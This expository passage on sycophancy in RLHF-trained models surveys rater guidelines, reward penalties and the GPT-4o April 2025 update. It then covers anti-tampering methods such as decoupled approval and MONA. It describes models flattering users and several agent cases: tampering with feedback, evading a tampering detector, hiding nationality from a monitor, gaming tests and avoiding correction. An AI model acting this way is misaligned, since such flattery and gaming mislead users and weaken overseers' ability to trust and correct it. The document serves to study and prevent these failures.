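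A rater could not work from either passage alone. Raters usually have to choose between a warmer reply and a more accurate one, and they need to know which to prefer. "May politely push back" permits a correction without requiring one. A usable guideline would set an order of priority. Under such a guideline, raters might choose the reply that corrects a false claim, even if the other is kinder, and the kinder of two accurate replies. They should also not reward a reply for disputing something true, or the model may learn to contradict everyone.

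A written standard also has no effect on ratings from people who never apply it. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are not checking the reply against the Model Spec, so a company can have a good specification and still train on ratings that don't reflect it.

Instructions do affect automated judges' ratings, but improving them has a limited effect. In the rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, rubrics that played down values such as supportiveness lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with a neutral judge. Sharma and colleagues tried something similar on Claude 2's reward model, adding a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. They had an earlier model, prompted to be sycophantic, write 4,096 replies to each of 266 misconceptions, then selected the reply to each that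 the reward model scored highest.

On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the added exchange requesting truthfulness picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets of replies contained no correction. Across all the misconceptions, the request closed only part of the gap between the reward model and that judge. The remaining gap probably reflects the reward model's inability to detect some falsehoods, which no instruction would fix.

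### Helping raters to apply the guidelines

Human raters have the same limitation. The idea that ratings cause sycophancy comes mainly from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, who tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When users challenged correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers traced this partly to the preference for agreement described earlier. That preference had only a small effect on any one comparison, since no single feature of a response changed its chance of winning by more than about 6%.

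The study also suggests two ways to help raters, one of which is to combine more people's judgements. Five crowd-workers judged each pair of replies about a misconception, and the researchers looked at both the average and the majority choice. A majority vote can correct errors that people make independently, but not errors that most of them share. If most raters believe that antibiotics cure colds, adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer.

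Raters can share moods as well as beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how sustained strain at work could change annotators' mood, and so what they reward. Because people on the same project work under the same conditions, their ratings could all shift in the same direction. Companies often check quality by measuring how much raters agree, which would not detect a shift they all share.

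The other suggestion is to assist the raters. A fact-checking tool lets a rater look up the claim about antibiotics before choosing. A critique, usually written by another AI model, points out possible faults in a reply, such as a citation that does not exist. Both help when raters accept the standard but lack the knowledge to tell which reply meets it. Neither would help if the guidelines required raters to choose the most supportive reply. A model that writes critiques can also use them to persuade the rater.

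Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers judged without assistance, so the results show why raters might need it, but not how much it helps. A developer can measure the benefit by having raters judge the same pairs with and without the tool, on questions with known answers. The pairs should include some where the user is right, because a tool that finds fault with everything would also make raters reject responses that correctly agree with the user.

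### Data: who rates, and on which cases

The dataset contrasts in the previous section suggest that it matters who the raters are and how they are asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative groups of annotators and sampling for diverse views. Their figures also show why an overall average is a poor guide to choosing raters. Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF look similar overall, but in Chatbot Arena the preference for more agreeable responses rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake for the user to 16.3 points when the stakes were high, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9.

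Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend balancing the data before training. Suppose, as an invented example, that users are right in 90 of 100 comparisons and that raters always choose well, preferring agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong. A reward model that has learned only to favor agreement will predict 90 of the 100 choices correctly. If the developer gives each of the other ten comparisons nine times as much weight, that model will predict only half of the weighted choices, and training will correct it much more strongly.

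Giving more weight to cases where the user was wrong only works if raters chose the correction. Chatbot Arena's raters leaned towards responses that agreed with invalid moral claims, so giving those cases more weight would make the model more sycophantic. Those pairs need to be rated again before their weight is increased.

Balancing also depends on knowing which users were right. In about 92% of cases, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automated grader matched human judgements of whether a response agreed inappropriately. Errors matter more when one group is rare. If a grader mislabelled 8% of the claims in the example above, the group that gets extra weight would contain about seven valid claims alongside nine invalid ones. Weighting the two groups equally would then give the truly invalid claims about 29% of the total weight instead of half.

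### Data: who writes the responses

Balancing agreement between preferred and rejected responses would not have prevented the rise in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3, because its preference data was already balanced. They scored each response with Shapira and colleagues' measure of how strongly it endorsed the user's stance. Agreement appeared in 5.93% of the preferred responses and 6.41% of the rejected ones. When only one of two responses endorsed a true premise, it was preferred 87.3% of the time, while endorsing a false premise usually counted against a response.

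Blank and colleagues confirmed on Tülu 3 that the sycophancy came instead from the contrast between the models that wrote the responses. Tülu 3's original preference data, in which an AI judge chose between responses from a pool of models, had slightly lowered sycophancy. When the researchers kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write new responses, with the large model's always preferred, sycophancy more than doubled during preference training.

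They recommend taking preferred and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, for example by having a judge choose from a large pool. Changing the training algorithm is less promising. Six other methods that learn from a contrast between good and bad responses produced at least as much sycophancy as the original method, though training the model only to imitate the preferred responses produced less than half the increase in sycophancy.

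Raters never saw some of the data that needs repair. Yang and colleagues argue that developers should start with the text used for pretraining and SFT. During SFT, the rate at which SmolLM3 gave way to pushback rose from 24.5% to 53.4%. The SFT datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal pattern for sycophancy tended to involve personas, subjective topics and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad". A developer could review these datasets first, but the pattern may be responding partly to a cheerful tone. The developer would also need to retrain without the suspect datasets to see whether false agreement falls.

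### The reward: when training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive an exact condition for when optimizing a reward makes a model agree more often with a false belief. For a single prompt, in the ideal case where training finds the best possible solution:

agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

A is 1 for a response that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. As before, r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization. Cov is the covariance over the responses the starting model would write, and it measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the same responses. Agreement therefore increases if e^(βr) tends to be larger for agreeing responses than for correcting ones, and decreases if it tends to be smaller.

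For example, suppose 30% of the starting model's responses agree with the user and 70% correct the user. Every agreeing response gets a reward of 0.5 and every correcting response gets 0, so the reward gap is 0.5. The optimization strength is 2.

1. The value of e^(βr) is e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, for an agreeing response and e^0, or 1, for a correcting one.
2. The average Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1, or about 1.52.
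3. Because A is either 0 or 1 and rewards are constant within each group, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), or about 0.36.
4. Dividing 0.36 by 1.52 gives an increase of about 0.24, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%.

The repair that Shapira and colleagues propose is an agreement penalty. When the user's belief is false, training uses r − λA in place of r, which takes λ off the reward of every agreeing response. The smallest penalty that prevents amplification is

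λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing responses and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. In the example, λ is ½ × log(2.72/1), or 0.5. The penalty cancels the reward gap and agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The rest of what the model learned from the reward therefore changes as little as possible.

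Real rewards vary within each group, so a few very persuasive responses can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction earns 1, while 95% of agreeing responses earn 0 and the other 5% earn 4. The average agreeing response earns only 0.2, so the reward appears to favour correction. At an optimization strength of 0.5, agreement falls from 30% to about 26%. At a strength of 1, however, it rises to about 37%, because training has made the rare high-scoring responses much more common. A developer who compares average rewards, or tests only with light training, could approve a reward that makes the final model more sycophantic.

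Counting how often raters prefer agreement can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose raters compare one agreeing reply with ten corrections. For each of the first nine corrections, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply, but 99% prefer the tenth correction. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these choices exactly will give the corrections a slightly higher average score than the agreeing reply, because its one large loss outweighs its nine narrow wins. An audit of preference data therefore needs to record how strongly raters preferred each response.

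The penalty has been easier to justify than to use. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it, though they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several responses. The developer has to know which users are wrong, because penalizing all agreement would also punish the model for confirming true beliefs. An automated detector must also distinguish soft endorsement of a false belief from neutrality, and a model under strong optimization may find ways to endorse the belief without triggering the detector.

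Another option is to edit the reward model itself, but the results are mixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports an attempt to remove the internal direction that separates agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement. The experiment measured how often a reward model that had been right switched to the user's wrong answer, across five reward models and four sets of questions. The rate fell in 17 of the 20 combinations, in one case from 36.5% to 16.0%. But for one model on mathematics problems it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, so the edit needs testing on each kind of question before use.

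### Amplification is not origin

The checkpoint results from Yang and colleagues, in which most sycophancy was present before preference training, are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory because the theory starts from whatever model the earlier stages produced. In the worked example, optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72, whether the starting model agrees 30% of the time or 5%. The theory does not explain where that starting rate came from.

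The same arithmetic shows what each repair would achieve. Suppose cleaner SFT data lowered the starting rate from 30% to 5%, while the reward gap and optimization strength stayed the same.

| Repair (invented figures) | Agreement before reward training | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 54% |
| Agreement penalty of 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| Cleaner SFT data | 5% | 13% |
| Both | 5% | 5% |

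Cleaning the data helps more than the penalty in this example, even though the faulty reward is still in place. If the SFT data improved less, the penalty could help more than the cleaning. A larger penalty could also offset some of the earlier damage. A penalty of 1.5 would reduce agreement from 30% to about 5%, but it would move the model further from what raters otherwise preferred and increase the reward for fooling the detector.

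Other findings fit this account. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in the prompt, so training can amplify an existing tendency. Sharma and colleagues saw sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, and reasoned that a reward model strongly opposed to it should have trained it away. Yang and colleagues found that preferred responses activated the sycophancy pattern more than rejected ones in all three model families, yet preference training raised measured sycophancy in fewer than half of their comparisons. A bias in the data can evidently be too weak, or too mixed across prompts, to raise sycophancy overall.

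Blank and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way. Agreement was no more common in OLMo 3's preferred responses than in the rejected ones, so a simple penalty on visible agreement in that data would have had little to correct. The theory applies when agreeing responses earn more reward, but a developer who checks only the training examples may not see that they do.

### Splitting the reward into parts

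If raters like both, a single score does not distinguish agreement based on good evidence from agreement based on a user's credentials. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) replaced the single score with five terms in *Pressure, What Pressure?*. They wrote pairs of short evidence summaries that supported opposite answers to the same question, such as whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The simulated user always argued for one of the answers, as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate.

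For each summary, they recorded what the model answered when the user applied no pressure. Four of the terms rewarded the model for

- staying close to that answer under pressure,
- following the evidence it had been given,
- taking a clear position when the evidence contradicted the user, and
- getting the facts right in mathematics and physics.

The fifth term penalized hedging and agreement with the user's opinion. A model that always agreed or never changed its answer would lose reward when doing so went against the evidence.

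They then tested five of the trained models on forms of pressure that training had not included. When the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in every model, from a starting rate of 69% to 80%, so the models still gave way more than half the time. They gave way to "Are you sure?" much less often to begin with, and that rate fell by 0 to 4 points. The extra praise that models gave to work the user claimed to have written fell by 2 to 7 points.

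The training reduced only some kinds of sycophancy. On the advice benchmark that Yang and colleagues also used, the models validated users less and gave more direct guidance, but they were no better at challenging a user's framing of a problem or at judging who was in the wrong. They had learned to resist claims of authority, which helps little when the problem is how the user describes the situation. And because the reward compares the model's answer under pressure with its answer without pressure, a model that misreads the evidence from the start can be rewarded for repeating the mistake.

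The new reward also had loopholes. In an early run, the model learned to write very short, noncommittal replies. These all earned similar scores, which left the model with almost nothing to learn from. In response, Mohsin and colleagues gave no reward to replies under 60 words, added a round of supervised training first, and restricted how far the model could drift.

### Giving other people a veto

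Facts and evidence summaries are of limited use when someone asks for advice about a quarrel with a partner. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models flatter users in such cases partly because training considers only the user. Its method changes the standard to include other people the advice would affect.

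A frozen copy of the model first names three people with a stake in the situation. If a researcher asks whether to have an AI write their conference reviews, these might be the papers' authors, the conference official in charge and the researcher's partner. The model in training then writes ten varied replies. The frozen copy plays the user and each of the three people in turn, deciding whether that person would veto each reply. Training ranks replies that everyone accepts above replies that anyone vetoes. The user has a veto, so harsh replies can lose too.

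| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice: gap from how often people endorse the user's action | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |
| Statements of intent to cause harm: model endorses the action | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Conflicts in which an online community blamed the user: model clears the user | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| One conflict told from both sides: model clears both tellers | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

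These are much larger changes than the rubric experiment produced, and the method needs neither human ratings nor a stronger model. Preference data made with an 8-billion-parameter model also reduced sycophancy in a model four times as large. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a separate model for each test, so the table does not show that one model could do well on all four. On the test that used the community's verdicts, the trained model also overcorrected, blaming more users who had done nothing wrong.

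A plausible new objective can still fail if it only forbids endorsement, because it can reward a model for avoiding the subject. In the same study, the researchers trained another model to prefer neutral replies. When users intended harm, this model took an explicit position only 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the model trained with vetoes. When one user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it replied that the user's feelings were valid and did not address the cheating.

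The vetoes come from a model's guesses about other people, and those guesses may contain stereotypes. The targets are also open to dispute, because the members of one internet forum do not represent everyone's views on what makes a verdict fair. A developer using this method still has to decide whose objections count.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure began with changes that each looked like an improvement when tested separately. The company added user ratings as a reward signal and changed how the model used memory and newer data. It believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal.

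A small change in weights can reverse what training rewards. Suppose a correction scores 0.6 higher than flattery on the primary signal, but 1.0 lower in user ratings. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the correction scores 0.12 higher overall. At 40%, flattery scores 0.04 higher. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published the real weights.

OpenAI's review before launch relied heavily on the same kind of evidence. It compared the new model with the old one in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare results such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. Training had already pushed the model towards responses that earn a thumbs-up, so the favourable results were weak evidence that the model was better. OpenAI's other behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the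 model was "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed every change at once, so its success does not show which one caused the problem.

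OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its launch reviews. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

The incident fits an objective failure if users understood what they were getting and liked it. A thumbs-up would then have accurately recorded enjoyment, and the mistake would have been giving enjoyment too much weight. OpenAI's explanation that the primary signal had lost influence supports this reading. The repair would be to reduce the weight of user ratings, or to ask users a better question, such as whether the reply had pointed out any problems with their plan. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so rewriting it would have changed little.

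The same facts fit a channel failure if the flattery changed how users judged the replies. Someone who has just been told that an impulsive decision is brave may sincerely rate the advice as good, then change their mind once they see the consequences. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, suggests this explanation. In it, the company attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback that did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Lowering the weight of thumbs-up ratings would also limit the damage in this case, but the remaining ratings would still be distorted.

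Long-term satisfaction is a better signal only if the model's influence wears off. After months with a flattering assistant, a user may depend on it and report being satisfied for the wrong reason.

Having outside raters rescore the conversations would best distinguish the two readings, but neither account reports such a test. If the results pointed to a channel failure, OpenAI would need ratings that the model could not affect.

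## Separating feedback from the model's influence: how decoupling works

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for decoupling a model's ratings from its behaviour. The method cancels influence that raises every rating by the same amount, but it does not stop a reply from persuading the person who rates it, which is the case that matters most for language models.

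### How decoupled approval works

Uesato and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and trains on the answers. The assistant could raise its scores by being useful, or by gradually making the user easier to satisfy. Their model separates the true feedback, which corresponds to the uninfluenced rating, from the feedback that the learning algorithm receives. The agent's actions change the state of the world, and some states distort the feedback before it reaches the algorithm.

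The feedback is a rater's approval, a score for how good an action's overall consequences are likely to be. Training can then handle one action at a time, without adding up later rewards.

In ordinary training, the agent takes an action and the rater scores that same action. If the action interferes with ratings, every rating it receives is distorted. Decoupled approval uses two actions at each step.

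1. The agent's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action, picks an action, and the agent carries it out.
2. The same policy independently picks another action for the rater to score. The agent does not carry this one out, although by chance the two may be the same.
3. The rater scores the second action. Whatever the first action did may distort the score.
4. The learning algorithm makes the second action more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. The size of the change depends on the score.

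An agent that tampers still distorts a rating, but the distorted rating is for an action that the policy chose independently. Uesato and colleagues compare this to a supervisor who scores each action before the agent takes it, so the action cannot affect its own score. Decoupling has a similar effect without making the agent wait for a score.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same offset to the score of any action the rater might consider. Let k be the rated action, d(k) its true approval, and c the offset caused by the action taken. Let g(k) be the adjustment to the policy that makes k more likely. Each update is then proportional to (d(k) + c) × g(k), and on average

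average of (d(k) + c) × g(k) = average of d(k) × g(k) + (average of c) × (average of g(k))

The last term splits into the average of c times the average of g(k), because c depends on the action taken, g(k) depends on the rated action, and the policy picked the two actions independently. The average of g(k) is zero because the action probabilities always add up to one, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. The offset therefore drops out, and the average update is the same as it would be with true approval. In ordinary training the action taken is also the rated action, so c is largest when g(k) points towards tampering, and the offset stays in the average update.

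### A worked example

Suppose an agent can either do honest work or tamper with its feedback. Honest work has a true approval of 1 and tampering has 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever the rater scores next. In ordinary training, the rater next scores the tampering itself, so tampering gets a 5 and honest work gets a 1.

Now suppose the developer uses decoupled approval, and the agent currently picks each action half the time. Four combinations are equally likely.

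| Action taken | Action rated | True approval | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Honest work | 1 | 1 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest work | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 5 |

Honest work gets an average rating of 3.5 and tampering gets 2.5. Tampering has raised both averages by 2.5, so honest work is still ahead by 1. If the agent tampered less often, both averages would be lower but the lead would be the same.

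The cancellation holds only on average. In the last row, a rating of 5 makes the agent more likely to tamper. The 6 in the row above has a larger opposite effect, but in a short training run the agent may by chance see more of one rating than the other. A large offset therefore makes training noisier, and the developer needs more ratings to get a reliable result.

A rating scale with a maximum also weakens the method. If raters cannot give more than 5, both actions receive a 5 whenever the agent tampers, and honest work's average lead falls from 1 to 0.5. If the agent always tampered, the ratings would not show which action was better.

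### The experiment in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. The learning algorithm received feedback as the distance between two blocks in the world, and the agent could push, carry or throw these blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the true and received feedback ever differed by more than 10.

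The experiments ran the approval agents with two learning algorithms. Policy gradients adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as in the steps above. Q-learning estimates how good each action is and favours the one with the highest estimate. The returns in the table count true points, which tampering could not inflate.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
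| Standard training on points | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with feedback it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, before any decoupling. Standard training rewards an agent for walking over to the blocks so that it can tamper later. Approval training optimizes each action separately, so its agents tampered only when they came across the blocks while collecting apples. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by about two-thirds for policy-gradient agents and about half for Q-learning agents. The reference agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its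 6% tampering was probably accidental. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more than the reference agent.

The tampering detector shows the danger of relying on a penalty instead. The researchers trained a neural network to detect tampering, and it caught every previously unseen tampering episode by a standard agent. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, ending the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. The agent eventually learned to go back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered in 46% of episodes without setting off the detector.

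The agreement penalty described earlier could fail in the same way. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, or combining it with a training method that doesn't reward undetected tampering. A release check can still fail if the agent learned during training to evade the detector.

### When the rated text itself sways the rater

In the earlier example, the assistant recommends antibiotics to a user with a cold and cites an invented study, and the annotator believes it. Suppose an accurate reply has a true approval of 1. The misleading reply has a true approval of 0, but it adds 5 to its own rating because it convinces whoever reads it.

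A developer using decoupled approval would send the user one reply and give the annotator another that the model had generated independently. Whichever reply the user saw, the annotator rates the accurate reply 1 and the misleading reply 5. Training favours the misleading reply by 5 to 1, as it would without decoupling. The offset now depends on the rated text, so it doesn't cancel.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the feedback for queries about the same action. For example, an agent might plant a fake expert endorsement of its own plan where the rater will find it. They suspect that decoupling could still work if the agent rarely takes such actions. The arithmetic supports this when the action must be carried out before it can raise its own rating. If the agent tampers 10% of the time, a rating of tampering includes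 the extra 5 points only 10% of the time. The average is 0.5, less than the 1 for honest work, so training discourages tampering. If the agent tampers more than 20% of the time, the average exceeds 1 and training encourages tampering.

A persuasive reply is worse because the rater has to read it to rate it, so it raises its own rating every time, however rarely the model sends it to users. The table compares average ratings in each case, listing honest work or an accurate reply first and tampering or a misleading reply second.

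| Case | Bad option chosen 10% of the time | Bad option chosen 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 against 5 | 1 against 5 |
| Decoupled, and tampering raises every rating | 1.5 against 0.5 | 3.5 against 2.5 |
| Decoupled, and tampering raises only its own rating once carried out | 1 against 0.5 | 1 against 2.5 |
| Decoupled, and the text raises its own rating when read | 1 against 5 | 1 against 5 |

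Decoupling can still help with some of an assistant's influence. A user who has enjoyed a conversation may rate any further reply more generously, which is close to a common offset. Comparisons between two replies already remove such an offset, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between their scores, and adding 5 to both leaves that difference unchanged. Decoupling therefore helps more when people rate single replies, as with a thumbs-up. The company would have to change how it collects those ratings, because a thumbs-up normally applies to the reply the user has just received.

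Decoupling and comparisons don't remove an influence that changes what the user believes. Someone who has spent an hour hearing that their business plan is brilliant will probably rate further praise higher and criticism lower. A developer can check for this by having users score the same replies before and after they talk to the model, including some replies about the plan and some about unrelated topics. If all the scores rise by about the same amount, decoupling or comparisons should help. If scores for praise of the plan rise more than scores for criticism of it, the developer needs raters from outside the conversation or ratings given after a delay.

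### What else decoupling assumes

The method also assumes that true approval is accurate. In the apple experiment, approval came from a neural network that had learned the task from rewards no agent could alter. Human raters would be less reliable, and decoupling makes their job harder because they have to judge an action the agent didn't take, without seeing what it would have led to.

Uesato and colleagues also leave open whether an agent could still have an incentive to tamper outside training, even if checks prevented tampering during training. Their analysis mostly treats each situation separately, but a neural network applies what it learns in one situation to others. A goal failure therefore remains possible.

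### MONA: removing the reward for preparing the rater

A model can use one reply to influence how the user rates a later one. Standard reinforcement learning encourages this, because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. Suppose a flattering first reply earns 0 but raises the rating of the second reply from 1 to 6, while a useful first reply earns 1 and leaves the second rating at 1. The total is 6 with the flattering reply and 2 with the useful one, so training favours flattery.

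Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They replace the later rewards in the training signal with an overseer's forecast:

- Standard training: reward for this action + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward for this action + overseer's approval of its likely future usefulness

In the example, MONA gives the flattering reply 0 and the useful reply 1, plus whatever the overseer adds to each. An overseer who sees no future benefit in flattery adds nothing for it. The model can still learn a multi-step plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps. The overseer may take as long as needed to forecast an action's future benefit, but must not base the forecast on what happened after the action.

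MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets an undeserved reward by combining two or more steps that would not have worked separately. The overseer doesn't have to notice the trick, because training gives the model no incentive to take the first step if that step looks pointless and earns nothing by itself.

But the model can still gain by influencing the approval it gets for its current action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but point out that it still has one to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. They say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy within a single reply. MONA adds little when developers already train on ratings of single replies, since each reply gets credit only for its own rating. It matters more when they train on whole conversations or long tasks.

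#### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with standard reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in each. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. Standard training taught the model to write very easy tests, so its measured reward was high even though its code did badly on a separate set of tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

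In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained with the standard method almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

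The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. In the neural-network version, standard training produced this behaviour in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, according to data checked by Heath (2026) in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

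These results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step tricks, but the researchers designed the settings to elicit them. They also told the programming model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement in training. None of the experiments measured flattery or changes in a human rater's beliefs.

#### Approval that depends on results

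In one variation of the loan task, a frozen copy of a model made the decision after each rewrite, and the researchers used that decision as the approval for the rewrite. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, because the model in training no longer controls the later step. That model nevertheless learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy used the information without being trained to cooperate. Separating the models didn't protect the feedback, because the text still influenced the frozen copy that produced it.

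Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether an action looks sensible in advance. In their safest option, overseers ask whether the action would help them complete the task themselves. A less restrictive option is to ask whether it would help the agent, without observing what the agent does next. If overseers instead wait for the final result and score every action by it, this is the same as standard training.

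#### The cost and the 2026 follow-up

MONA can prevent a model from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who gave the move a low score in advance would have trained the program not to play it. Letting the agent plan a few steps further ahead can improve its performance, but in Camera Dropbox it also made blocking the camera more likely.

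In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. The case for prevention has since become stronger. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that AI agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, sometimes despite instructions not to. But a model can carry out one of the report's examples, writing the expected answers directly into the code, in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues list it as a trick that MONA would not prevent.

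Another practical problem is that the overseer in the original Camera Dropbox experiment had perfect foresight, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced it with two models that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to blocking the camera, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval score. The best of these runs produced no reward hacking, but it achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

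The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because the agent had barely learned to do anything. Heath trained it for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment used about a million. A longer run would show whether the agent learns to do the task, to exploit errors in the predictions, or both.

### Related designs and what each one needs

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes decoupled approval as a special case of a broader idea. A developer first identifies a "delicate" part of the world, which is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a user's political beliefs. Training then calculates the reward as if that part had developed as it would under some default behaviour, so the agent gets no credit for rewards it earns by changing that part.

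Their main test was a simulated system that recommended articles and earned a reward for each click. Users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them, so it could earn more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. The researchers treated tastes as delicate and scored the system as if, for example, users still had their original tastes. Tastes still changed, but more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations shifted them somewhat.

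Path-specific objectives therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm when the agent has no incentive to cause them. This may not hold for flattery, since an assistant could weaken a user's judgement just by being pleasant. The developer also needs a causal model that predicts how the user would have changed under the default behaviour. Experiments alone generally can't provide such a model for effects that unfold over several steps, so the developer must add assumptions or use a simulator.

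A simpler design has the agent score all future plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function later. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns this idea into a practical training method. However, the current reward function has to be right. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Under one version of the design, the agent avoids the user who would correct the mistake, because it would collect fewer rocks after the correction. Under another version, the agent ignores the effect of corrections when it plans, so it neither seeks nor avoids them.

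Uninfluenceable reward learning addresses agents that are still finding out what people want. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts that the agent's actions cannot change. They compare three instructions. An agent told to follow the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that goal, but an agent told to follow whatever the envelope contains an hour from now can write its own. An agent told to follow the goal that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on cannot change its goal by writing a new note.

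An agent can also distort feedback by refusing to ask for it. In one of their experiments, a simulated child had to choose between collecting money as a banker, worth 10, and a stethoscope as a doctor, worth 1. Both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The child's learning process treated the two careers as equally likely to be right until it asked, so the child avoided both parents and took the money. It expected a score of 4.9 but scored −0.1 by the parents' standard. An agent that used the answer its mother would have given under a fixed default policy went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

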